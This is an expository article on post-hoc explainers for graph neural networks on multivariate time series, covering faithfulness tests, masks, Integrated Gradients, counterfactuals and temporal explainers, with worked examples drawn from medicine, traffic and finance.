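# Explaining graph neural network predictions on multivariate time series: post-hoc explainers, faithfulness tests and their use in medicine and finance

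## Graph networks for multivariate time series and what an explanation of them claims

A multivariate time series tracks several quantities over the same period, such as the signals from electrocardiogram leads, the speeds recorded by sensors along a road network, the prices of a group of stocks or the activity of bank accounts. These quantities often influence one another or respond to the same causes, so the recent past of one can help to predict the next values of another. A graph neural network is a neural network that operates on a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) surveys twelve fields, including traffic, healthcare and fraud, and describes such networks as the default model wherever data have relational structure. When the data are time series, each series becomes a node, and the network predicts from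 each series' own history and from information that arrives along the edges. Researchers call this a spatiotemporal graph neural network, where "spatial" means "across the series", even for stocks, which have no location.

Such a network outputs a number or a label but no reasons for it. An explainer is a method that reports which series, links and moments drove a given prediction. A cardiologist or a bank's investigator may act on that report. Judging whether the report is true requires knowing what it is a claim about, which in turn requires knowing how the network produces its prediction.

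### The input and its edges

The input is an N × T × F array, with N series, T time steps and F features per series at each step. The T steps are the look-back window, the part of the past that the model receives. *EvoBrain* (Kotoge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) detects epileptic seizures from electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. In its larger dataset, N is 19, with one series per electrode channel. The paper divides each 12- or 60-second window into short segments, which serve as the time steps, and uses the strengths of different frequencies within each segment as the features.

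An adjacency matrix stores the edges as an N × N table whose entries are the weights of the links between pairs of series. Some applications have a natural adjacency matrix. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Time Series* (2023) describes the usual ways to set the entries for physical links. An entry is either 1 if a road or railway directly joins two locations and 0 otherwise, or 1 divided by the travel distance, so that closer sensors have stronger links.

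Where no physical network exists, modellers often compute the links from the data. They may use the correlation between two series, their cosine similarity, or a test of Granger causality, which checks whether the past of one series improves the forecast of another. Kotoge and colleagues take the absolute cross-correlation between each pair of EEG channels and keep only the strongest links for each channel. They repeat this for every segment, so the graph changes as a seizure develops. Many earlier seizure studies computed the graph once, from the first segment, and kept it fixed.

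The network can also learn the matrix while it learns to forecast. *Connecting the Dots* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used way to do this. Each series gets two vectors of adjustable numbers, which start out random. A learned transformation turns these into two matrices, M₁ and M₂, with one row per series, and the link weights are computed from M₁M₂ᵀ − M₂M₁ᵀ. Swapping two series flips the sign of their entry, and the network then sets negative entries to zero, so a link between two series can run in only one direction. Each series keeps its k strongest links, and training adjusts the vectors along with the rest of the network to reduce the forecast error. Wu and colleagues describe the result as "stable and interpretable node relationships". The relationships are stable by design, because the matrix no longer depends on the input after training. A low forecast error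 does not establish that they are interpretable, because training will keep any link that lowers the error on the training data, including one between series that have no connection outside that data.

An explainer that names the edge from B to A may therefore be naming a road, a statistical resemblance or a fitted parameter, and these support very different conclusions. (Whether the graph adds any information at all is a separate matter, which needs tests of its own.)

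### One prediction, step by step

*Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca and colleagues, 2025) sets out a template that covers most of these models. In its simplest form, the network first encodes the window of each series i as a vector hᵢ, the state of node i. The encoder is either a recurrent network, which reads the time steps in order and keeps a running summary, or a convolution, which slides a short filter along the series. All series share the same parameters.

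Message passing follows. Each node updates its state from a weighted combination of its neighbours' states:

new hᵢ = ξ( W₁hᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ W₂hⱼ )

The sum runs over the neighbours j of node i, aⱼᵢ is the weight of the edge from j to i, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned parameters, and ξ is a simple nonlinear function. One round brings in information from the immediate neighbours, and each further round reaches one step further. In this version, the adjacency matrix alone fixes how much each neighbour counts. Other versions, including those with attention, compute the weight from the states of the two nodes, so the same edge can matter a lot for one input and very little for another. Cini and colleagues found that these adaptive schemes forecast better in most of their experiments. Because their weights change with the input, an explainer cannot describe the model's behaviour with a single table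 of weights.

A readout then turns the node states into an output. For forecasting, it reads each node's final state separately. To classify a whole recording, it first pools the states of all nodes; the seizure detector of Kotoge and colleagues takes the maximum across electrodes and passes the result to a classifier. Anomaly detection usually needs no labels. The modeller trains a forecaster on normal data and uses the gap between forecast and observation as the anomaly score, and the survey describes splitting that score by series to find the ones responsible. A large gap at one sensor shows where the forecast failed, but not which inputs produced the forecast.

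A prediction can depend partly on information that is not in the input. Many forecasting models store a learned vector for each series that summarizes its typical behavior. Cini and colleagues report that adding such vectors to a recurrent model that uses no graph cut the mean absolute error on METR-LA, a standard benchmark of traffic speeds, from 3.54 to 3.15. An explanation that divides credit among nodes, edges and time steps has no obvious place for the contribution of these vectors.

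A forecaster small enough to work by hand has all the same pieces. Series A has three neighbours, B, C and D, and

forecast for A = 0.5 × (last value of A) + 0.5 × (mean of the last values of B, C and D).

The encoder keeps only the last value of each series, one round of message passing averages the neighbours, and the readout returns the result unchanged. With A = 2, B = 6, C = 3 and D = 0, the neighbours' mean is 3 and the forecast is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

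Even though this model's formula is fully known, we can't say which neighbour mattered until we specify what change to the input we are considering and what we are comparing the result with. The formula gives all three neighbours the same weight, but B has the largest value, C equals the neighbours' mean, and D adds nothing to the sum but still counts as one of the three when the formula divides. Explainers differ in the change and comparison they use. Real networks are harder to explain because nobody can read their formulas.

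### How time and graph combine

The template above processes all the time steps before it passes messages over the graph. Cini and colleagues call this design time-then-space; others call it time-then-graph. Interleaved designs, also known as time-and-space, alternate between the two kinds of processing, as Wu and colleagues' model does. With a 12-step window, an interleaved model passes messages along the edges for each of the 12 steps, whereas a time-then-graph model does so only for the summaries at the end.

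The time-then-graph design needs less computation and seems to lose little accuracy. *On the Equivalence Between Temporal and Static Graph Representations for Observational Predictions* (2021) shows that it is as expressive as the interleaved design in general, and more expressive when both are built from standard graph networks. Marisca, Bamberger and colleagues (2025), in *Over-squashing in Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, rebuilt Graph WaveNet, an interleaved forecaster, as a time-then-graph model. Its error on METR-LA was 3.00, against 3.02 for the original.

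Two models can thus forecast about equally well but move information along quite different routes. In the interleaved model, we can ask whether the edge from B to A mattered at 8:05 or at 8:30. In the time-then-graph model, that edge carries one summary of B's whole window in each round, so finding which times mattered requires examining the encoder. An explanation therefore applies only to the trained model it was made for, even if another model is equally accurate.

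Marisca and colleagues proved that stacks of causal convolutions, filters that combine each step only with earlier ones, tend to favour earlier steps over the latest ones as layers are added. This is because earlier steps have more routes to the output. Suppose each layer combines a step with the one just before it. After five layers, one route leads to the output from the newest step, five from the step before it, and ten from the step before that. The number of routes enters an upper bound on influence, so trained weights may still counteract the effect. It did appear in practice, however, when standard convolutional networks with more than five layers failed to copy the last of 16 random values. The analysis does not cover recurrent models. An explanation that points to the oldest part of the window may therefore be right about the network even if it looks wrong to a domain expert who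 expects the latest steps to matter most.

All of this assumes that the series are sampled at the same times. Longa, Lachi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for temporal graphs*, distinguish two ways of representing a graph that changes. A snapshot model takes the state of the whole graph at regular intervals, which suits ECG leads, sensors and daily stock prices. An event model takes a stream of time-stamped changes, such as a new edge between two nodes. Bank transfers fit the second form more naturally because, as *UTG* (2024) notes, an edge in a transaction network begins and ends at the same instant. Suppose an account receives money at 9:00 and sends it on at 9:05. A daily snapshot contains both edges but loses their order, which may be what an investigator cares about.

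Event models also store the past differently. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three stages: each event updates a memory vector for the nodes involved, a second stage combines these memories across the current graph, and a third produces the prediction. An old transfer can therefore still affect the output through the memory. The natural units of explanation for an event model are past interactions, and *GRExplainer* (Li, Wang and Yan, 2025) looks for a small set of them that strongly influenced the prediction, whereas an explainer for a snapshot model would name nodes, edges and time steps.

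### A claim about the model and a claim about the world

An explanation here is a claim that particular nodes, edges and time steps drove a model's output, whether the explainer expresses it as scores or as a mask over the input. "This lead shows the infarct" and "this account launders money" are different kinds of claims, because their truth depends on the patient or the account holder rather than on the model.

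In the small forecaster, suppose D reads 0 because its sensor has failed, while the road beneath it is full of traffic. An explanation that D's reading lowered the forecast can be correct about the forecaster and so help the engineer find the broken sensor. But someone who took it as a statement about the road would wrongly conclude that the road was empty.

Published work can easily confuse the two kinds of claim. Kotoge and colleagues plot the ten strongest edges in their model's graph for sample recordings. The edges are weak and scattered in a normal recording, concentrated in one region during a focal seizure, and strong across the whole brain during a generalized one. They consider this promising for surgical planning, which depends on locating the tissue where seizures begin. The plot could be read as supporting at least three claims: that the signals at two electrodes resemble each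 other, that the seizure score depends on the edge between them, and that the seizures start there. It is mostly evidence for the first. The network uses the edge weights in its computation, but a large weight may not change the output. Kotoge and colleagues do show that accuracy falls when they remove the graph component, so the graph as a whole contributes on average, but this doesn't establish that ten particular edges matter in one patient's recording.

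A similar gap affects tests that plant a known pattern in artificial data and check whether the explainer finds it. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, warns that it is not always clear whether the model used the planted pattern. If the network reached the right answer in another way, an explainer that correctly reports how it did so will score lower.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

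The standard terms, faithfulness and plausibility, come from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. For a graph network, "reasoning process" can only mean the computation from input to output. An explanation of an ECG prediction is plausible if, for example, a cardiologist finds the highlighted leads convincing.

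Either property can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, yet the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached any answer. So neither expert approval nor better human performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness entirely, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need one. That seems right for large networks, but people can judge explanations of the four-series forecaster, which makes it useful for checking explainers.

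Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. For graph networks, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls an explanation sufficient if changing everything outside it doesn't change the prediction, and necessary if changing the explanation itself does. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a low score on either makes the result low. An evaluation must also account for the explanation's size because, as *BAGEL* points out, the full input is a faithful explanation but a useless one.

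*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models, proposes a more practical reading in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone told that B mattered to the forecast for A should be better able to predict that forecast when B drops from 6 to 5. This usefully ties faithfulness to something a user can do with an explanation, though the result will depend on which related inputs the tester picks.

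These measures are proxies, and they can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since each proxy rests on its own assumptions and conclusions vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation must lose something because it simplifies, so researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

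### Post-hoc explainers and self-explaining models

A post-hoc explainer analyzes a trained model without changing its accuracy, but the explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. A self-explaining model outputs an explanation with each prediction, in the hope of avoiding this mismatch.

*Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) presents a network for static graphs whose score is exactly the sum of the contributions it reports, so the explanation is faithful in this sense by design. This restricts the form of the model, which must be a sum of separate terms.

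Most self-explaining graph networks offer no such identity. They select part of the graph and predict from it, so one can test them by feeding that part back in and generating a second explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes how existing models then give a different explanation. On data with human-annotated explanations, the differences fell mainly on unimportant edges and the important ones stayed fairly stable, which makes the failure less serious. It still supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method.

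### What accountability would require

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes for which people ask for explanations, including learning, assigning blame, and justifying a decision to others, and it treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model works. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

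Whatever local law requires, holding someone accountable for a model's output requires a reason that others can check, contest and act on. Suppose a bank's network flags an account and the explainer names one transfer. An auditor should be able to alter that transfer, rerun the model and see the score change. The account holder should be able to reply that the transfer was rent, and the bank should be able to correct the record or lift the flag. If the explanation is unfaithful, the account holder can produce the lease and the investigator can accept it, but the score will not change, because it came from a different edge in the graph.

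## How post-hoc explainers score nodes and edges

A post-hoc explainer tries to identify the nodes and edges that a prediction depends on. Some explainers give every node or edge a score, called an attribution. Others return a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale parts of the input or the messages passed between nodes. Others return a counterfactual explanation, a smallest change to the input that changes the prediction. The basic methods for graphs appeared mostly between 2018 and 2021. The original experiments used graphs without time steps, such as molecules and artificial graphs with planted patterns.

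### Attention weights

In a graph attention network, the message-passing weights are a candidate explanation that requires no extra computation. A softmax function makes them positive and makes them add up to 1 for each node, so they can look like shares of credit.

But a neighbour contributes its attention weight times its message, and later layers can enlarge, cancel or reverse the result. In the four-series forecaster (A = 2, B = 6, C = 3 and D = 0), each neighbour has a weight of 1/3 in the mean, even D, whose message is zero. Attention weights also have no sign, so a neighbour that lowers the output still gets a positive weight.

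Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, point out two further problems with attention weights. The network computes one set of weights for the whole graph, so an edge has the same weight whichever node's prediction we want to explain. An edge also has a separate weight in each layer, and a direct neighbour can also be reachable in two steps through a cycle, so it is unclear which weights to use. For a comparison, they averaged the weights across layers. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, studied language models that contain graph networks and found that gates, which also multiply messages, can adjust a message's scale rather than filter out unimportant messages.

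Attention weights may still track importance in a particular model, but researchers would have to test this in each case, because the way the network computes the weights does not guarantee it.

### Saliency and Grad-CAM

The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. *Sensitivity analysis*, or saliency, uses the size of this gradient as the input's score. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) applied this method to graph networks, scoring each node or edge by the squared norm of its gradient. A variant, guided backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, so that only inputs that raise the output receive scores.

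In the four-series forecaster, a small increase in B, C or D raises the forecast by one sixth of that amount, so all three neighbours have the same gradient. The gradient correctly describes how the forecast would react to small changes, but it does not show how much B's high reading added to the forecast.

Saliency can also miss an important input. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, describe saturation, where the output barely changes with the input. If a seizure detector gives a probability of 0.999, its gradients may be close to zero even for the electrodes that raised the probability that high.

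Grad-CAM came from image recognition, and *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) adapted it to graphs. Grad-CAM scores the nodes' internal states rather than the input. For each node, it multiplies each component of the state by the gradient of the class score with respect to that component, then adds up the products. Its predecessor, CAM, uses the classifier's weights instead of gradients and works only if the network averages the node states and then applies a single linear layer. Some versions of Grad-CAM average the gradient over all nodes, while *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin et al., 2024) uses each node's own gradient and sets negative totals to zero.

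By the last layer, each node's state already contains information from its neighbours, so a high Grad-CAM score for one ECG lead may reflect a signal that arrived from another. In forecasting, the prediction for A depends only on A's final state, so the version with separate gradients gives every other series a score of zero at the last layer. Applying the method to an earlier layer avoids this, but the user then has to choose which layer.

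Both methods originally focused on nodes. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021) extended them to edges and compared them with an adaptation of LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. The LIME version did best in the paper's experiments.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced it for neural networks in general. The user picks a baseline input x′, and the method moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, adding up the gradients on the way:

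IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores then satisfy an identity called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) score edges in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* by giving each edge a gate between 0 and 1 and integrating from all gates closed to all gates open. The edge scores add up to the difference between the output of the intact graph and the output with every gate closed.

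In the forecaster, let b, c and d be gates that scale the messages from B, C and D. The output becomes

forecast for A = 1 + b + 0.5c

The gradient is the same everywhere on the path, so the edges from B, C and D score 1, 0.5 and 0. These scores sum to 1.5, the difference between the full forecast of 2.5 and the forecast of 1 when no messages arrive.

Completeness fixes the total but not how the method divides it. If we score the readings themselves against a baseline of 0 for every series, A, B, C and D get 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. With a baseline of 3 for every series, they get −0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Both sets satisfy completeness, and both are correct. D's reading of 0, for instance, contributes nothing relative to a baseline of 0 and lowers the forecast relative to a baseline of 3. Zero is often a poor "neutral" value for time series. A traffic speed of zero, for example, means a jam.

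Recent studies use different baselines. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark built on molecular graphs, uses all zeros because its networks predict "no pattern" for that input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for graph-based models of the Earth system, uses the long-term average of each weather field, so its scores explain how a forecast differs from the forecast for average conditions.

The position of the gate matters as well. Di Mauro and colleagues place it either on the message, after the network has computed its weights, or on the edge, before the network computes them. With gates on the edges, the forecaster has to recompute its mean:

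forecast for A = 1 + 0.5 × (6b + 3c) / (b + c + d)

When all gates are open, the gradients for B, C and D are now 0.5, 0 and −0.5, where the message gates gave 1, 0.5 and 0. D lowers the forecast in this version because its presence in the mean dilutes the other two. (Closing all the gates would leave a mean over no neighbours, which is undefined. Standard graph convolutional networks avoid this by counting each node among its own neighbours.)

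In practice, a finite number of steps replaces the integral, so the identity holds only approximately. *GNN-VIEW* measured the gap and found that more steps close it but make explanations slower. At four steps, the gap still varied considerably from case to case. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) accumulates attributions over several paths instead of one straight line, so it loses completeness.

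### Learned masks

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, looks for a small subgraph G_S on which the model still makes the same prediction. Its formal objective is to maximize the mutual information between the prediction Y and the subgraph:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's class probabilities are. Since the trained model does not change, H(Y) is constant, and the best subgraph is the one that leaves the model least uncertain. A graph with M edges has 2ᴹ subgraphs, which is far too many to try. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a mask value m between 0 and 1, multiplies the adjacency matrix by these values, and uses gradient descent to reduce

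−log P(predicted class | masked graph) + λ₁ Σ m + λ₂ Σ [ −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) ]

The log-probability term preserves the prediction, and the λ₁ penalty keeps the explanation small. The expression in square brackets is the entropy of a single mask value, which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so the λ₂ penalty pushes each edge towards being fully kept or fully dropped. A cut-off then removes the edges with low values. A separate mask selects node features in a similar way.

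Deriving this loss from mutual information requires assuming that the model is convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, and rely instead on their finding that the method often reaches good explanations anyway. So we shouldn't read a mask value of 0.8 as an 80% probability that the edge matters.

*GNNExplainer* calls its method model-agnostic, meaning that it applies to any message-passing architecture, but the method still needs gradients and a model that accepts fractional edges. Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, could not run it on a digit classifier that did not accept fractional edges. More than one version of GNNExplainer is also in use. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, the implementation in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks, applies the mask to the messages after normalization rather than to the adjacency matrix,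 and the two versions generally rank the edges differently.

The four-series forecaster shows how much depends on the size penalty. Its output is a number, so let squared error take the place of the log-probability, and let each mask value be exactly 0 or 1, with a penalty of λ for each edge kept. The target is the original forecast of 2.5. D's message is zero, so keeping D costs λ and gains nothing. That leaves four candidates:

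| Edges kept | Output | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 2.5 | 0 | 2λ |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 + λ |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| None | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

For λ below 0.25, the best explanation is {B, C}. Between 0.25 and 2, it is {B}, and above 2 it is the empty set. The model, input and forecast are the same in all three cases, so the explanations differ only because of λ, a setting of the explainer. Someone who saw only {B} might conclude that C had no effect, even though C's message added 0.5 to the forecast.

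The problem remains with fractional masks. If mask values can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the penalty is λ times their sum, then for λ below 0.5 the mask value of B stays at 1 and that of C is 1 − 2λ. At λ = 0.1, C has a mask value of 0.8 and the output is 2.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, C again disappears from the explanation when λ exceeds 0.25.

Ying and colleagues used a size penalty of 0.005 in all their experiments and separately capped the number of edges. On artificial graphs, they set the cap to the size of the planted pattern. A cardiologist or an investigator does not know in advance how large the correct explanation is.

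A mask can also preserve the prediction while leaving out edges the network used. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a task in which a network takes a star-shaped graph with coloured edges and predicts whether edges of one colour, such as black, outnumber those of another, such as blue. GNNExplainer kept a single black edge. That edge alone is enough to produce the answer "more black", but the network had to use all the black and blue edges in the original graph. Measured against those edges, GNNExplainer had 100% precision and 16.8% recall, while Integrated Gradients had 88.3% precision and 93.5% recall. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the failure hindsight bias, because the search starts from a known answer and finds the smallest set of edges that would reproduce it.

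GraphMask trains a small network on many examples to decide whether each edge in each layer can be removed. The network's only inputs are the node states and the message available at that point, not the final prediction. GraphMask reached 98.8% precision and 100% recall. When it was optimized separately for each example, recall dropped to 26.2%, which suggests that its performance depends mostly on learning across examples.

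PGExplainer, from Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, also learns across examples. Its small network takes the model's final states for the two ends of an edge and outputs a number ω. If the prediction concerns one node, the state of that node is a further input. During training, the method draws a random ε between 0 and 1 and computes the mask value

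m = σ( (log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ )

where σ is the sigmoid function. When the temperature τ is low, m is almost always close to 0 or 1, with a probability of 1 equal to e^ω / (1 + e^ω). This imitates a yes-or-no choice for each edge but still has a gradient, so the small network can learn from the trained model's predictions on masked graphs.

After training, PGExplainer can score the edges of a new graph without further optimization. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer. But the method no longer checks its mask against the model for each new case. Its explanation of an unusual recording therefore depends on what the small network learned from other recordings, which may be a poor guide to the cases people most want explained.

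### Searching for a subgraph

Masks score edges individually, so the edges above the cut-off may not form a connected group. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which considers only connected subgraphs. It starts from the whole graph and removes nodes one at a time until the subgraph is small enough. The possible sequences of removals form a tree, which the method explores with Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries many branches at first, then concentrates on those that have scored well.

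The score is an estimate of the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player and each surrounding node as another. It repeatedly draws a random set S of the other players and computes

f(S together with the subgraph) − f(S)

where f is the predicted probability when all nodes outside the given set have their features set to zero. The average of these differences is the score. Because the subgraph appears in many different company, the score takes account of nodes that matter only in the presence of others.

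Yuan and colleagues keep this feasible with two approximations. They count only nodes close enough for their messages to reach the subgraph, and they draw 100 random sets instead of going through all of them. On 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, an explanation took 77.8 seconds on average. It took 865 seconds without the restriction to nearby nodes, and more than 10 hours without random sampling. For some models, exact Shapley values can take much less computation. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), an experimental survey, still describes SubgraphX as unsuitable for large graphs because the search tree grows exponentially.

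The size limit serves the same purpose here as λ does in a mask. When the method explains the forecast of A, it leaves A's own features in place. With a limit of two nodes, the best subgraph is {A, B}, with a score of 1, and with a limit of three it is {A, B, C}, with a score of 1.5. The choice of baseline matters again because the method sets features to zero. D already reads 0, so it can never receive any credit.

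### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network near one input. Vu and Thai's PGM-Explainer uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. It picks nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, and records whether the prediction changes significantly. It repeats this 400 to 4,000 times, discards variables that show no statistical dependence on the outcome, and fits a Bayesian network to the rest.

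The surrogate gives conditional probabilities. In an example from Vu and Thai, a node has a 47.2% probability of receiving its predicted label when nothing is known about the other nodes, and 65.8% once the state of one particular neighbour is known. These are probabilities over the random alterations, so they describe how altering the input in this way affects the prediction.

A Bayesian network can represent effects that a list of separate scores cannot. The four readings in the forecaster average 2.75. Replacing B with this average lowers the forecast by 0.54, replacing D raises it by 0.46, and replacing both lowers it by only 0.08. Whether disturbing D matters therefore depends on whether B has also been disturbed. However, the method may discard such pairs. It decides which variables to discard by testing them two at a time, and the proof that this is safe assumes that some Bayesian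 network captures all the dependencies exactly. An effect that appears only in combination can violate that assumption, so the method may discard the variables involved before it fits the network.

### Counterfactuals

Attributions and masks explain the prediction that the model made, while CF-GNNExplainer (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) looks for the fewest edges whose deletion would make the model predict a different class. It starts with all edges present, adjusts a mask by gradient descent, and rounds each value to 0 or 1 before testing the resulting graph on the original model. The loss rewards a change of class and penalizes the number of deletions. The method runs for up to 500 rounds and keeps the smallest set of deletions that changes the class. It recounts each node's neighbours every round, so a deleted edge is absent from the graph instead of carrying a message of zero.

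A counterfactual is easy to check, because anyone can delete the edges and rerun the model. Lucic and colleagues tested CF-GNNExplainer on three artificial datasets, and the counterfactuals it found deleted fewer than three edges on average. It found none for 21%, 7% and 39% of the nodes in these datasets. Random deletion found one for every node, though it removed about 503 edges on average on the densest graph. Counterfactuals therefore existed for the nodes where CF-GNNExplainer found none, so its failure to find one is not evidence that the prediction is robust.

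The counterfactual can include an edge that a mask would never keep. Suppose an alarm goes off when the forecast for A exceeds 3. The current forecast is 2.5, so the alarm is silent. If we delete the edge from D, the neighbours' mean rises from 3 to 4.5 and the forecast rises to 3.25, which sets off the alarm. Deleting B's edge lowers the forecast to 1.75, and deleting C's leaves it at 2.5. So the smallest counterfactual is the edge from D, which the message mask drops for every positive λ. If D's sensor has failed, an engineer needs to know that this edge is keeping the alarm silent.

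The original method only deletes edges and only explains predictions about single nodes. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes several successors, including one for brain networks that also adds edges. Brain networks all have the same set of nodes, as do graphs whose nodes are EEG channels or a fixed list of stocks.

### Access, cost and current use

An outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can use far fewer explainers than the team that built the model. Yuan and colleagues measured the timings below on 50 small molecules, using a single graphics processor.

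| Method | What it needs from the model | Cost per explanation | What the output means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Sensitivity of the output to small changes |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and internal node states | One forward and one backward pass | Contribution of each node's state at one layer |
| Edge Integrated Gradients | Gradients with respect to edge gates | A forward and backward pass per step | Each edge's part of the change from closed gates to open ones |
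| GNNExplainer | Gradients and support for fractional edges | 100 to 300 rounds of optimization; 16.2 seconds | A small set of edges that preserves the prediction |
| PGExplainer | Node states, and gradients during training | 0.02 seconds, after 362 seconds of training | Edges that resemble those that preserved other predictions |
| SubgraphX | Outputs only | 77.8 seconds | A connected group of nodes with a large average effect |
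| PGM-Explainer | Outputs only | 400 to 4,000 altered inputs, plus fitting | Dependence of the prediction on disturbing certain nodes |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Gradients with respect to edges | Up to 500 rounds, each growing with the square of the number of nodes | Edges whose deletion changes the class |

At these speeds, explaining 10,000 flagged accounts one after another would take SubgraphX nine days and GNNExplainer 45 hours. PGExplainer would need less than ten minutes, including training. Newer hardware would shorten all three times, but account graphs can be much larger than molecular graphs.

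Of these methods, Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer are clearly still used as points of comparison in 2026. Di Mauro and colleagues ran both on edges in November, although restarting GNNExplainer often changed its rankings. *WOMBAT* and *GNN-VIEW*, both from October, apply Integrated Gradients to input features rather than edges. Di Mauro and colleagues describe PGExplainer and SubgraphX but do not run them, and note that SubgraphX selects nodes, so its results do not convert directly into a ranking of edges. Longa and colleagues still included both in their 2024 comparison of twelve explainers, along with PGM-Explainer and Grad-CAM.

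## How explainers add the time dimension

An explainer has many more readings and edges to consider in a spatiotemporal model than in a static graph. With N series and T time steps, there are N × T readings that might matter and, if the graph can change at every step, up to N² × T edges. For 31 solar plants with just one measurement each per hour, a single day gives 744 readings and up to 23,064 edges.

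Neighbouring time steps tend to contain nearly the same information. *DGPExplainer* (Hu, Fan and Li, 2026) builds graphs from brain scans with a sliding window of 50 time points that moves forward 10 points at a time, so each snapshot shares 80% of its data with the next.

The four-series forecaster shows why this is a problem. If each series has two time steps with the same reading at both, and the encoder keeps the larger of the two, the forecast for A is still 2.5. Setting either of B's readings to zero leaves the forecast at 2.5, because the other reading is still 6, but setting both to zero lowers it to 1.5. An explainer that removes one reading at a time would therefore assign B no importance. A mask with a size penalty would keep only one of B's readings, and nothing in the model determines which. Shapley values would give each reading 0.5, half the effect of removing both.

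### One snapshot at a time

The simplest way to handle time is to explain each step separately and then look for explanations that hold over a longer period. He, Vu and colleagues (2022) did this in *An Explainer for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* for T-GCN, a recurrent snapshot model that forecasts traffic speeds. They compute the model's hidden state, its running summary of the earlier readings, from the original data and hold it fixed. They then disturb only the latest readings, 1,000 times, and use PGM-Explainer to fit a Bayesian network to the results.

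A day of 15-minute intervals yields 96 Bayesian networks. To find the ones that describe more than a single moment, the method scores each network on the data from every step in a period, using the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = log-likelihood − (log n / 2) × number of parameters

Here n is the number of disturbed samples. With n = 1,000, an extra parameter improves the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5. The temporal score is the average BIC over the period minus the average for a network with no edges. The method keeps a network if this score exceeds a threshold, unless a longer period containing this one also has a network that passes. It starts with the whole day and tries shorter periods only where no network passes, which avoids much of the computation.

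He and colleagues applied the method to taxi speeds on 156 roads in Shenzhen. The forecasts for one road depended on three nearby roads early in the morning, and on almost all roads within two steps of it between 19:00 and 23:00. The researchers suggest that traffic on this road is heavier in the evening, which is a hypothesis about the city. The paper does not test whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

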